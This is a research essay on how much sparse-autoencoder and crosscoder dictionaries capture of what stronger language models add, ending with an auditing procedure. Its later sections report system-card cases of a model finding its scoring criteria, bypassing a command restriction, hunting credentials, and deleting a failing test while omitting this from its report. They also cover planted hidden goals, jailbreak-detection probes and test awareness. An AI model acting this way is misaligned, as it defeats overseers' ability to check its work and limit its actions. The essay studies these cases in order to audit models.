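A small experiment shows how easily insufficient training can produce a misleading trend. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a personal research log from February 2026, compares Pythia-70M with Pythia-410M. Its author gave each dictionary 32 times as many latents as the activation had dimensions, and trained it on 10 million tokens. In the middle layer, splicing then raised the loss by a larger percentage for the bigger model at every number of active latents tested. The author retrained both dictionaries with 32 active latents on ten times as much text, and the order flipped:

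| Training tokens | Rise in loss, Pythia-70M | Rise in loss, Pythia-410M | Latents in use, Pythia-70M | Latents in use, Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 26.9% | 28.6% | 61.7% | 50.1% |
| 100 million | 10.2% | 8.0% | 94.7% | 94.1% |

After the shorter training, half of the latents in the larger model's dictionary never became active on the test text, so the dictionary's real capacity was much smaller than its nominal size.

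The percentages also exaggerate the larger model's initial disadvantage, because they are relative to each model's own loss. Pythia-410M's original loss was very likely more than 6% below Pythia-70M's. If so, after 10 million tokens, splicing already added fewer nats to Pythia-410M's loss than to Pythia-70M's.

The log is weak evidence for a trend in either direction. The author trained one dictionary per setting, and the two models' confidence intervals overlapped in the middle layer. The larger model's disadvantage was greatest with only 8 active latents, but the author retrained only the smaller model's dictionary at that setting. Retraining reduced the smaller model's rise in loss from 66% to 33%, so training mattered there too, and it's unknown whether retraining both dictionaries would have reversed the order.

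Still, the same problem could affect larger studies. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens a dictionary needs to converge grows roughly as n^0.6 for GPT-2 small and n^0.65 for GPT-4, where n is the number of latents. A dictionary with ten times as many latents therefore needs about four times as much text, and training both on the same amount favours the smaller one. When Koriagin and colleagues increased the training of dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B from 128 million to 1.28 billion tokens, for example, explained variance rose by 1.4 percentage points with 16,000 latents but by 4.7 points with 128,000.

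Insufficient training may also account for some of the difference in splice cost between Delisle and Tan's dictionaries for Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B.

### What the open dictionary suites can show

Large public suites should make such comparisons easier. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists two recent ones, Gemma Scope 2 for Google's Gemma 3 family and Qwen-Scope for the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. Both cover every layer and offer several dictionary sizes.

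He and colleagues also trained their own suite for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, but its settings change with model size:

| Model | Latents | Active latents | Training tokens | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16,000 and 65,000 | 80 and 160 | 5 billion | All |
| Qwen3-4B | 16,000 | 80 | 7 billion | All |
| Qwen3-8B | 65,000 | 160 | 9 billion | First nine |

Only the two smaller models have a shared setting across all layers, and He and colleagues haven't yet systematically evaluated the dictionaries for Qwen3-8B. On Qwen3-4B, dictionaries for the outputs of MLP blocks in the middle layers explained noticeably less variance than those for the residual stream. He and colleagues suggest that these blocks may contain more complex, entangled features. Yet splicing at MLP outputs did less damage than splicing at attention outputs, where the dictionaries explained more of the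 variance. On Qwen3-1.7B, doubling the number of active latents from 80 to 160 hardly changed the explained variance but generally reduced the damage from splicing. Comparing models only by explained variance could therefore give the wrong answer about which one loses more performance.

### What a fair comparison needs

The models should come from one family, with the same tokenizer, training text and kind of fine-tuning. Researchers should compare several layers at matching relative depths, because a single layer may be unusually easy or hard to reconstruct. Comparing checkpoints from one model's training would also help separate the effects of strength from those of size, because the checkpoints differ in strength but have the same number of layers and dimensions.

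The dictionary budget needs a precise definition. *AdaptiveK* (2025) describes dictionaries with 16,384 latents for eight models whose activations have between 512 and 5,120 dimensions, so the number of latents per dimension falls from 32 to about 3. Keeping that ratio constant would give the larger models larger dictionaries. Neither choice is obviously right, so researchers should report both. They should also vary the number of active latents and count how many latents are ever active. Gao and colleagues mention a dictionary with 34 million latents of which only 12 million were in use.

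Researchers should train each dictionary until more text no longer improves it, even if this takes longer for the stronger model. They should then repeat the training from several random starting points to see how much of the difference between models is due to chance.

A single dominant direction can make explained variance misleading when comparing models. In the middle layer of Pythia-410M, activations varied about 18 times as much as in Pythia-70M, and almost all of that variance lay along one direction. With 8 active latents, the larger model's dictionary explained 96% of the variance and the smaller model's explained 81%, even though the larger model's dictionary had more error relative to the length of the activation. Researchers should therefore also measure the error outside the dominant direction and report, in nats, how much the model's loss rises when the dictionary's reconstruction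 replaces the activation.

To test whether the shortfall persists, researchers need to train dictionaries of several sizes, spread over a wide range, for each model. A gap that closes as the dictionaries grow would count against a permanent disadvantage for the stronger model. Evidence for a permanent disadvantage would be the stronger model's error levelling off above the weaker model's across several dictionary designs and numbers of active latents.

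## Looking for features that only the stronger model has

A more direct test of the location claim is to look for the stronger model's advantage inside the dictionary, since measuring how much of an activation the dictionary leaves out doesn't show what it has captured. If the dictionary contains features that only the stronger model has, and removing them shrinks that model's lead, then the lost part of the lead can't have been only in the unexplained residual.

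Comparing two separately trained dictionaries is not enough to show that only the stronger model has a feature. Delisle and Tan's work on retraining shows that important features often fail to reappear in a second dictionary for the same model. A feature that appears only in the stronger model's dictionary may therefore be missing from the weaker model's by chance.

### Training one dictionary on two models

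A crosscoder avoids this problem by describing both models with a single list of latents. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in 2024. The researcher runs the same text through a weaker and a stronger model and records both activations for each token, written x_w and x_s here. One encoder reads the two together and produces one set of strengths:

z = σ(E_w x_w + E_s x_s + c)

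Each model then has its own decoder, which rebuilds its activation from those strengths:

x̂_w = b_w + z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + zₙwₙ

x̂_s = b_s + z₁s₁ + z₂s₂ + … + zₙsₙ

Latent i therefore has a single strength zᵢ on each token but two directions, wᵢ in the weaker model and sᵢ in the stronger one. The models can have activations of different lengths, because each has its own matrices. In the original version, training minimises a joint loss:

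‖x_w − x̂_w‖² + ‖x_s − x̂_s‖² + λ · (sum over all latents of zᵢ(‖wᵢ‖ + ‖sᵢ‖))

The last term is a sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight. After training, the researcher sorts the latents by their relative decoder norm:

rᵢ = ‖sᵢ‖ / (‖wᵢ‖ + ‖sᵢ‖)

A latent with a value near 0.5 contributes about equally to both models, so it counts as shared. If the value is near 1, the latent contributes almost nothing to the weaker model, so it counts as exclusive to the stronger one.

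### Features that appear during training

An earlier and a later checkpoint from the same training run make a convenient pair of weaker and stronger models. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) followed features through the training of three models with about a billion parameters each: Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM. Its crosscoders had 16,384 latents and were trained on the middle layer, using two or three checkpoints at a time. For Pythia, the checkpoints came after 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens.

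The tasks tested whether the model prefers verbs that agree with their subjects. After "The granddaughters of every customer", for example, it should prefer "don't" to "doesn't", although the nearest noun is singular. Pythia's accuracy on English examples rose from about chance to more than 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, and then stayed roughly level.

To find out which features mattered, Bayazit and colleagues estimated how much the right verb's advantage over the wrong one would shrink if a feature's strength were zero. Testing every feature separately would take too long, so they used integrated gradients, which estimates all the effects at once from the model's sensitivity at several points between zero and the actual strength. They then compared the sizes of the effects in the two checkpoints:

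relative indirect effect = later effect / (earlier effect + later effect)

They checked this measure by removing the ten most important features for each task, one at a time. The measure ranked features by how much more their removal would hurt one checkpoint than the other, and this ranking had a correlation of about 0.95 with the observed one. The correlation was lower for the relative decoder norm, at 0.79 for Pythia and 0.84 for OLMo.

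Early in training, many of the important features responded to particular strings, such as "-ans" at the end of a word, or to single words such as "woman". By 286 billion tokens, Pythia had important features for prepositions, multi-word names and nouns formed from verbs. In BLOOM, features that worked across several languages gradually replaced features for a single language.

A dictionary can therefore contain features that matter to a later checkpoint and apparently not to an earlier one. But the features that appeared after 4 billion tokens don't explain better accuracy on these tasks, because accuracy had already levelled off. Pythia may have started doing the same thing in a different way. The comparison between 1 billion and 4 billion tokens is more relevant, since Pythia learned some of the harder cases in between. New features also appeared in that comparison, including one for commas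 and one for the ends of first names, though several others had no clear interpretation. Bayazit and colleagues ranked the features individually and didn't measure how much of the improvement the new ones accounted for together.

Their crosscoders also did more damage to later checkpoints. This table gives the splice costs, in nats, for the crosscoders trained on three checkpoints:

| Model | Checkpoints (training tokens) | Earliest | Middle | Latest |
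|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 1 billion, 4 billion, 286 billion | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| OLMo-1B | 4 billion, 33 billion, 3 trillion | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| BLOOM-1B | 6 billion, 55 billion, 341 billion | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

Bayazit and colleagues attribute the smaller drops in performance at early checkpoints to the high original loss of those checkpoints, which have less performance to lose. The larger drops at later checkpoints are also what we would expect if the location claim were true. However, the dictionaries are small and were trained on only 400 million tokens, and three checkpoints shared each one, so a larger dictionary might narrow the difference.

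### When a shared feature looks exclusive

The crosscoders in that study used the sparsity penalty, which can make a shared feature look exclusive to one model. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) identified two ways this happens.

In an error called complete shrinkage, the crosscoder's sparsity penalty removes a shared feature from the weaker model. Suppose a feature adds a vector of length 3 to the stronger model's activation and one of length 0.8 to the weaker model's, and the penalty's weight, λ, is 2. The loss for rebuilding a vector of length a with length u is (a − u)² + 2u, which is lowest at u = a − 1, or at u = 0 if a is less than 1. The crosscoder therefore shortens the stronger model's vector from 3 to 2 and the weaker model's to zero. The feature now looks exclusive to the stronger model, and its contribution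 to the weaker model becomes part of that model's reconstruction error.

The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder uses a different latent in each model for the same concept. At activation z, one shared latent with a direction of length 1 in each model adds 2z to the penalty. Two exclusive latents, each with one direction of length 1, also add 2z in total, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared latent.

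Minder and colleagues detect both problems with a method they call latent scaling. They take a latent that seems exclusive to one model, find the multiple of it that best fits the other model's activations, and divide that by the multiple that best fits its own model's activations. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to one model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. They detect shrinkage by repeating the calculation on the unexplained residual alone, and decoupling by repeating it on the reconstruction alone.

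They tested this on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The crosscoder with the penalty marked 3,176 latents as exclusive to the chat model, but most of them failed the test. They then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which drops the penalty and keeps a fixed average number of active latents per token. Using two latents for one concept takes up two of those places, so training favors a single latent shared by both models. Most of the latents it marked as exclusive to the chat model passed.

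Bayazit and colleagues' relative indirect effects can't correct for a crosscoder that has shrunk a feature's direction to zero in the earlier checkpoint, because removing the feature then has no effect there either. Some features that seem to arrive late may therefore have been present, more weakly, all along.

### Models of different designs and sizes

Crosscoders can also have the opposite problem of missing exclusive features. A shared latent reduces the reconstruction error for two models at once, while an exclusive one reduces it for only one, so training favours shared latents. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, counter this by reserving some latents for each model. A reserved latent encodes and reconstructs only its own model's activations. On artificial data with known concepts, this design recovered more exclusive concepts than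 a standard crosscoder, but usually with more false positives. Every design they tried learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones.

The next comparison was between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The latents reserved for Qwen included one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and those reserved for Llama included one for American exceptionalism. Strengthening either latent shifted its own model's answers in the expected direction and had almost no effect on the other model. A comparison of GPT-OSS-20B with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model found a feature in the larger model that controls when it refuses to reproduce copyrighted text.

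These features concern political slant and refusals, not skill, so we learn little from them about what makes a model stronger. The number of exclusive latents isn't evidence either, because the researcher fixes it in advance. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that most of the latents identified as exclusive didn't correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, and that the American exceptionalism feature appeared in only four of five training runs. They also point out that an exclusive feature is an exclusive representation, not necessarily an exclusive concept. Llama may well have the concept of alignment with the Chinese Communist Party without a matching direction for it.

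The comparison in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the question because one model is clearly better than the other. The paper studies a training method in which a small student model writes answers and a stronger teacher scores every token. Its crosscoders covered the teacher and the student before and after training. A model dominated a feature if it had more than half of the feature's total decoder length, adjusted for the width of each model. With a 1.5-billion-parameter student, one 7-billion-parameter teacher dominated only 42 features and another only 30.

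In another pair, the student had 1.7 billion parameters and the teacher had 4 billion. The teacher averaged 36.3% on problems from three mathematics competitions, and the student averaged 9.7% before training, yet only 24 features had a much larger decoder norm for the teacher than for the student (a teacher share above 0.8).

Finding few exclusive features could mean that the dictionary missed the teacher's advantage, or that the crosscoder was biased towards shared features. The teacher may also use the same features as the student, but at better moments or with more suitable strengths. A standard crosscoder can't show this, because it gives each latent a single activation strength shared by all the models.

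Yu and colleagues measured feature strengths separately for each version of the student. They put one version's activation into both of the crosscoder's student inputs, left the teacher's input unchanged, and then repeated this with another version. Comparing the results shows how training changed the student's use of each feature.

Yu and colleagues applied this method to a student that had first been trained on the teacher's written solutions. This training raised the student's final accuracy from 18.6% to 21.9% without adding any new features that the crosscoder could detect. They then calculated how the training had changed the strengths of existing features, and added only that change to the activations of a student without the training. Its accuracy rose from 18.6% to 21.3%. When they shuffled which features received the change, accuracy fell to 15.9%.

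The added change consisted entirely of dictionary directions, so the dictionary could express most of this improvement even though no feature was new. The gain is small and uncertain (95% interval: 0.5 to 6.0 percentage points), and the comparison is between two versions of a small model rather than between a small model and a large one. Still, the result shows that a lack of exclusive features wouldn't confirm the location claim.

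*Learning to Read Out* (2026) covers a wider range of model sizes, with Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and 32 checkpoints for each. Its dictionaries describe the weights that turn a model's final activation into a score for each possible token, so they can't show what a dictionary of activations leaves out.

### Choosing text where the stronger model wins

To measure how much of the stronger model's advantage its features account for, a researcher needs text on which that model does better. *BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) describes a tool that finds such text automatically. The tool represents each word by 768 numbers from a separate language model, which capture the word's meaning in context, plus the probabilities that the two compared models gave the word. A sparse autoencoder trained on these vectors groups words that occur in similar contexts and show a similar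 difference in probability. The tool keeps only groups with a large typical difference, and another language model writes a description of each.

BehaviorBox doesn't use the compared models' internal activations, so its features are kinds of text, not parts of either model. This makes it suitable for choosing test inputs, because the choice doesn't depend on what a dictionary of those activations can represent.

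Tjuatja and Neubig compared the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2 on about 80 million words. The larger models' reported scores were better by 0.11 to 0.12 nats per word. They were better at predicting, for instance, archaic spellings, dialect and some kinds of bibliographic formatting, but the smaller Llama was better at predicting tab characters in stories.

To avoid selection bias, the researcher should find the groups in one part of the text and measure the models on another. Most of the groups concern style and formatting, so to study skills such as programming or mathematics, the researcher would have to add tasks that only the stronger model can do reliably.

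### Measuring what the exclusive features carry

With the text chosen, the researcher can split the stronger model's activation into three parts:

x_s = shared features + exclusive features + unexplained residual

The decisive measurement is to remove the exclusive features, the unexplained residual or both, and see how much of the stronger model's lead disappears. In this invented example, the intact stronger model has a loss of 4.00 nats on the chosen text and the weaker model 4.70, so the lead is 0.70 nats:

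| What the researcher removes | Stronger model's loss | Share of the lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.00 | 0% |
| Exclusive features | 4.28 | 40% |
| Unexplained residual | 4.21 | 30% |
| Both | 4.63 | 90% |

Removing both the exclusive features and the unexplained residual shrinks the stronger model's lead by more than removing each alone does in total, which suggests that each can partly make up for the absence of the other. The exclusive features account for 40% of the lead when the residual is present and 60% when it is absent. The residual accounts for 30% when the exclusive features are present and 50% when they are absent. If the separate reductions had added up to more than the joint reduction, part of the lead would have needed both at once.

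The exclusive features should first pass latent scaling, preferably in a crosscoder with reserved latents, whose strengths depend only on the stronger model. As a control, the researcher should remove shared features that are as common and as strong as the exclusive ones. If that hurts the stronger model on the chosen text just as much as removing the exclusive ones, the exclusive features have no special role in its lead. The researcher should also repeat the whole measurement on text where the two models do equally well.

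A stronger model may also get part of its lead from using shared features better. The method that Yu and colleagues used could test this on two checkpoints of the same model. A researcher would set the shared features in the later checkpoint to their strengths in the earlier one, then measure how much of the later checkpoint's lead disappears.

None of these studies made the full measurement on a stronger and a weaker pretrained model, and it isn't clear that anyone has. Minder and colleagues came closest, with the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They started from the base model's activation, replaced one part of it with the chat model's version, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and those of the intact chat model.

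Replacing the base model's reconstruction with the chat model's removed 59% of the divergence over whole responses, and replacing the unexplained residual instead removed slightly more. But over nine tokens near the start of each response, replacing the reconstruction removed 78%, and replacing the residual removed much less. On those early tokens, the half of the chat-specific latents with the highest relative decoder norms alone removed 50% of the divergence, while the other half removed 6%.

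The dictionary therefore captured much of how the chat model begins a response, but over whole responses, the part it left unexplained accounted for at least as much of the difference between the models as the part it captured. This is weak evidence about stronger models, because chat training mostly changes how a model responds, while additional pretraining also adds knowledge and skill. About 40% of the chat-specific latents were active mainly on the markers that separate conversation turns, which have more to do with format than competence.

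### What exclusive features can refute

The extreme form of the location claim is that everything the stronger model adds is in the unexplained residual. A single feature that only the stronger model has would refute this if removing it reduced that model's lead. The late features that Bayazit and colleagues found make the extreme form implausible for small models, although they didn't measure how much of a lead those features account for.

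The ordinary form of the claim is weaker, and finding features that only the stronger model has isn't enough to refute it. Suppose replacing the stronger model's activations with a dictionary's reconstruction preserves 60% of the abilities that model adds and 95% of the abilities both models share. Exclusive features could account for all of that 60%, but the added abilities would still depend more on the unexplained residual than the shared ones do.

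The exclusive features that crosscoders find are also a biased sample. Like any dictionary, a crosscoder learns common features more easily than rare ones, and its bias toward shared features makes rare exclusive ones even harder to find. Prepositions occur in almost every sentence, so finding a late feature for them is little reason to expect the same dictionary to contain one for a skill the model rarely uses.

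## Auditing a frontier model through its dictionary features

An auditor may want to show that a feature is active in a model and affects what it does, for example that a feature for bypassing security makes the model search for credentials it shouldn't have. A dictionary can support this claim even if it misses a lot. The auditor may also want to conclude that the model lacks some ability or aim because its dictionary has no feature for it. This requires showing that the dictionary would have contained such a feature if the model had that ability or aim.

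### Presence and absence

To test whether a feature affects behaviour, an auditor can steer the model by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activation. If α is the size of the addition, the later layers receive

x + αdᵢ = x̂ + e + αdᵢ

The sum still includes the unexplained residual e, so the model keeps everything the dictionary missed, and the result doesn't depend on the quality of the reconstruction. Adding any large vector can change a model's behaviour, so auditors should also try random vectors of the same length as a control. They need to check what the feature responds to as well, since a latent labelled "deception" might be active only on fiction about deception.

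An audit can miss an ability for many reasons. The dictionary may be too small to include the relevant feature, or the auditor may have misread the feature's description. The latent may not activate on some text that contains the concept. The ability may come from an unusual combination of common features, or the model may represent it at a layer for which nobody has trained a dictionary. The auditor's prompts may also never elicit the ability.

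How much a negative result is worth depends on coverage, which is the probability c that the audit would find the feature if the model had the ability. Suppose the auditor's probability for the ability was p beforehand, and the audit never raises false alarms. It will then find nothing either because the ability is absent, with probability 1 − p, or because it is present and the audit missed it, with probability p(1 − c). The probability that the model has the ability after all is

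p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)

If the prior probability p that the model has the ability is 20%, a negative audit lowers it to about 2% when coverage c is 90%, 11% when c is 50%, and 18% when c is 10%. Neither the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) nor the increase in loss from splicing in the dictionary's reconstructions measures c, because both are averages over text that may rarely involve the ability.

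### A planted goal

In 2025, Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden goal and tested whether several teams of researchers could find it. Nanda described the experiment in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Most of the teams found the goal, though only some could use an SAE. The winning team had one, and its member in New York finished before the members on the Pacific coast started work. The Pacific coast members then formed a separate team, which did less well.

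This is good evidence that features can help an auditor find something real, but weaker evidence that the auditor needs them. The two teams from the original group did not do equally well, so skill or luck must have affected the results. One of the researchers who ran the game later pointed out that semantic search, which searches text by meaning and needs no access to the model's activations, had also worked well.

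The game is also weak evidence about coverage, since it involved one goal and the auditors knew there was something to find. If an audit finds all of n planted goals, the highest miss rate compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is 95% for one goal, 26% for ten and just under 10% for thirty. Even with thirty successes, the bound would apply only to goals like the planted ones, which may be easier to find than a goal that arises by accident in ordinary training.

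### Detecting harmful intent

Also in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared dictionary features with plain linear probes. They tested how well each could detect that a user wants something harmful, even when the prompt includes a jailbreak, which is extra text meant to get the model to comply. The activations came from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The linear probe could use the whole activation, while the SAE probes could use only one or a few latents.

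They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 1,014 similar ones. The harder test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training. Some of the harmless prompts were deliberately confusing, such as a request to repeat a harmful text in capital letters.

Smith and colleagues measured each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored about 0.999 even on the new kinds of prompts. No single latent fit the training prompts well. A probe using about 20 latents did, and it also did well on similar prompts, but it was distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new kinds. The researchers had expected it to do better there, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

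They also trained linear probes on the dictionary's full reconstruction, which tests whether the information is there at all, in any combination of latents. The table shows how much worse these probes did than probes on the original activation:

| Dictionary | Drop on training prompts | Drop on similar prompts | Drop on new kinds of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gemma Scope* | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
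| *Gemma Scope*, fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

An auditor who tested the first dictionary only on familiar prompts would have seen less than a twentieth of the loss. A drop of 0.048 in AUROC can mean that a probe misses many more harmful prompts. If the scores for harmful and harmless prompts follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.999 catches about 98% of harmful prompts while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. At 0.951, with the same rate of false flags, it catches about half.

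Smith and colleagues give several possible reasons why the SAE probes did poorly. One is that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would need many latents to express it. Another interpretability researcher similarly objected that a perfect dictionary might still not produce better classifiers than an ordinary probe, so the comparison doesn't test whether a dictionary is complete. The objection is fair for probes that used only a few latents, but it doesn't explain the drop for probes on the full reconstruction, which could use every latent at once.

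The missing information isn't evidence for the location claim, because the experiment included no weaker model and recognising a harmful request isn't an ability specific to frontier models. The experiment does show that a dictionary can lose part of a safety-relevant concept that the model represents clearly.

The dictionary was still useful in preparing the data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and only the harmless dataset contained questions. The researchers removed this and other accidental differences before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods without a dictionary were about as good at finding such problems. Like *SAEBench*, the accompanying post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE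 Probing*, suggests that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to a dictionary's performance on practical tasks.

### Following a computation through error nodes

Auditors may also want to know how a model arrived at an output. An attribution graph shows which active features contributed to later features and to the chosen token. An error node holds whatever the dictionaries fail to reconstruct at a given layer and token. The graph shows how much an error node contributes to later steps, but not what it contains or where its contents came from.

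Researchers can use two numbers to judge how far to trust such a graph. The first is how often the replacement model, which is built from interpretable components, predicts the same next token as the original when the errors aren't added back in. The second is the share of the total contribution that passes through error nodes.

The share of an explanation that passes through error nodes grows with the explanation's length. Suppose features supply 80% of the input at every step and error nodes supply the rest. If an explanation goes back five steps, only 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the contribution passes through features the whole way. With 95% at every step, it would be 77%. Greenblatt made a related point in the comments on the 2023 dialogue. He expected imperfect understanding to do more harm when a connection is weak, either because the path is long or because many small effects add up.

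A path through recognisable features can show that those features contributed to an answer, and an auditor can confirm this by steering the features. But even if no path runs through a feature for deception, deception may have influenced the answer through an error node.

### Features in the 2026 system cards

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document describing the model's abilities and safety tests, uses dictionary features throughout its analysis of the model's internal workings. The researchers trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and picked out latents for concepts such as deception, cheating on tasks and awareness of being tested. They regularly sampled transcripts from the later stages of training and flagged a transcript if the highest activation of any of these latents reached the top 1% of a reference set. A Claude-based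 program grouped the flagged transcripts and helped remove those in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. People reviewed the most worrying groups.

This monitoring found real problems. In one transcript, a feature for strategic manipulation became active while the model searched its file system for its scoring criteria, which it eventually found. In another, features for snooping and for bypassing security became active while the model worked around a restriction on running commands. But people review only the flagged transcripts, so they can't tell how many problems the monitoring misses. To estimate that, they would also have to read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts.

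A feature's label isn't enough to predict the effect of steering it. In a transcript where the model hunted for login credentials, Anthropic strengthened a feature for unsafe and risky code, and the model stopped and refused to continue. When they weakened the same feature, the hunting also decreased, but the model did the task by ordinary means instead. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and its wrongness, so a small increase can encourage the action and a large one can trigger a refusal. The effects of individual features also often changed during training, and these analyses used earlier versions of the model, so an auditor should repeat the steering tests on the final version.

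The same card describes two cases in which features were absent. In the first, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and didn't mention this in its report. Anthropic examined the activations with a verbaliser, a version of the model trained to describe single activations in words. On about 10% of the tokens, its descriptions mentioned how a grader might judge the work, although the model never wrote about grading. Anthropic found dictionary features for breaking rules, but none for awareness of a grader. It trusted the verbaliser, although the verbaliser tends to invent details, and suspected that the dictionary was too small to have learned the feature.

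In the second case, the model had been told not to read certain database records, but its search was too broad and returned the answer to its task. No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the mistake was an accident. Here the negative finding has some support, because features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active once the answer appeared, which shows that the dictionary had relevant features that could respond in this transcript. It could still have lacked a feature for planning such a search in advance.

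Anthropic's account of these methods doesn't give the dictionary's reconstruction quality or how much the model's loss rises when the reconstructions replace its activations. A reader therefore can't convert that rise into an equivalent reduction in training compute, or judge how likely the dictionary was to contain features for the abilities that distinguish Mythos Preview from earlier models.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) groups its analyses of the model's internals under the reliability of the alignment assessment. The card's summary of that assessment cites automated behavioural tests and monitoring of the model's use inside the company, but doesn't mention features. This arrangement makes internal evidence a check on behavioural evidence rather than a replacement for it.

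For the Claude Mythos 5 system card, which Anthropic published in June, the UK AI Security Institute tested whether models could tell real deployment data from synthetic copies. When asked to compare pairs, Mythos 5 was right 84% of the time and Mythos Preview 72%. The institute found it unclear whether models can act on the belief that they are being tested without mentioning it, so it couldn't be confident that good behaviour in its tests would carry over to real use. A dictionary that could show no such belief was present would fill an important gap, but that negative finding would be reliable only if the dictionary had been proven to cover such beliefs.

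### How complete an explanation has to be

Greenblatt's worry about low explained performance applies most directly to claims that a model lacks something. In the comments on the dialogue, he argued that if researchers don't understand much of what a model gained from its training compute, an explanation can look good to them even though the part they don't understand could contain almost anything.

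Nanda has since reached much the same view about guarantees. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he no longer expects interpretability researchers to understand a model well enough to say that "there's not enough things I don't understand left to contain the deception". He doesn't think any other method can guarantee that a model isn't deceptive. But he still expects partial understanding to be useful for testing models, monitoring them with little compute and investigating incidents.

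The remaining disagreement is over when partial understanding is better than an ordinary probe. One commenter on the dialogue gave the example of a model with one feature for "this statement is true" and another for "people believe this statement". If the two features agree on every example researchers can label, the researchers can't tell which one their probe has learned. With a dictionary, they might find both features and notice that one depends on features for social reasoning, without having to understand the rest of the model.

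Greenblatt found this somewhat reasonable but expected it to go wrong in practice. Researchers might find 30,000 features that all look a little like truth, with no exact match and no clear line between good and bad candidates. He asked why anyone who doesn't need precision wouldn't train a probe instead, and pointed out that researchers could also examine what a probe's direction depends on.

The harmful-intent experiment gives Greenblatt's worry some support, because no single latent captured the concept as well as a probe did. However, the task had thousands of labelled examples, and probes should do best with that kind of data. Features have their clearest potential advantage when such labels can't exist, as in the commenter's case, or when an auditor doesn't yet know what to look for. Even then, the auditor can't safely conclude that something is absent.

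### Training a dictionary on the audited subject

Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion working latents to include a feature for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. An auditor who cares about one subject can try to make do with a smaller dictionary by training it on text where that subject is common.

One researcher compared three ways to do this on layer 12 of Gemma 2B, using collections of textbooks with between 1 million and 10 million tokens per subject. The options were to fine-tune a general dictionary on the textbooks, to train a small new dictionary on them, or to keep the general dictionary and train a small one on its unexplained residual. In the last option, the small dictionary S learns to produce what the general dictionary G leaves out:

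S(x) ≈ x − G(x)

The combined reconstruction is then G(x) + S(x).

Fine-tuning the general dictionary and training a fresh one both restored the model's loss on the textbooks slightly better than training a dictionary on the unexplained residual. But fine-tuning hardly changed the latents, and their descriptions stayed the same, so an auditor would have learned nothing new from them. The residual dictionary's features were rarer in web text and less like those in the general dictionary. Two people rated features for mathematics and biology without knowing which dictionary they came from, and judged the residual dictionary's features to be more specific to the subject than the fresh dictionary's.

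The experiment used one small model, and the ratings were subjective. It still suggests that loss is the wrong measure for choosing a dictionary for an audit, because the dictionary with slightly worse loss revealed more. Training on the right text doesn't guarantee success, though. Smith and colleagues found that fine-tuning on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe, and that adding the probe's own prompts to the training text made no significant difference.

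### An audit procedure

Before relying on a negative finding, an auditor should test the method on a model known to have the ability. For example, Claude Opus 5 is substantially behind Claude Mythos 5 at turning software flaws into working attacks, according to Anthropic's card for Opus 5, so an auditor with access to both could run the test on Mythos 5 and use Opus 5 as the weaker model. For a hidden aim, the auditor would need a copy of the model trained to have that aim, and could use the original for comparison. The auditor should then use the same kind of dictionary, with the same settings, on the model under investigation.

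If a step below fails, the auditor should stop treating a feature's absence as evidence. Features that are present can still be useful if steering confirms their effects.

1. Measure the splice cost on text that exercises the ability, and the success rate on tasks that require it. Ordinary web text won't do. The auditor should stop if the spliced model can no longer do the tasks, since the dictionary has then either lost something they need or distorted it too badly for the later layers to use.

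2. Calculate the surviving share of the stronger model's lead over the weaker one on the same tasks. A share that isn't clearly above zero is a reason to stop, because the dictionary hasn't been shown to preserve anything that the weaker model lacks. There is no agreed minimum above zero, so the auditor should choose one before seeing the results. This test also needs the random-noise control. If the noise does as much harm as the splice, the test can't establish what the dictionary contains, and the auditor still can't count the missing features as evidence.

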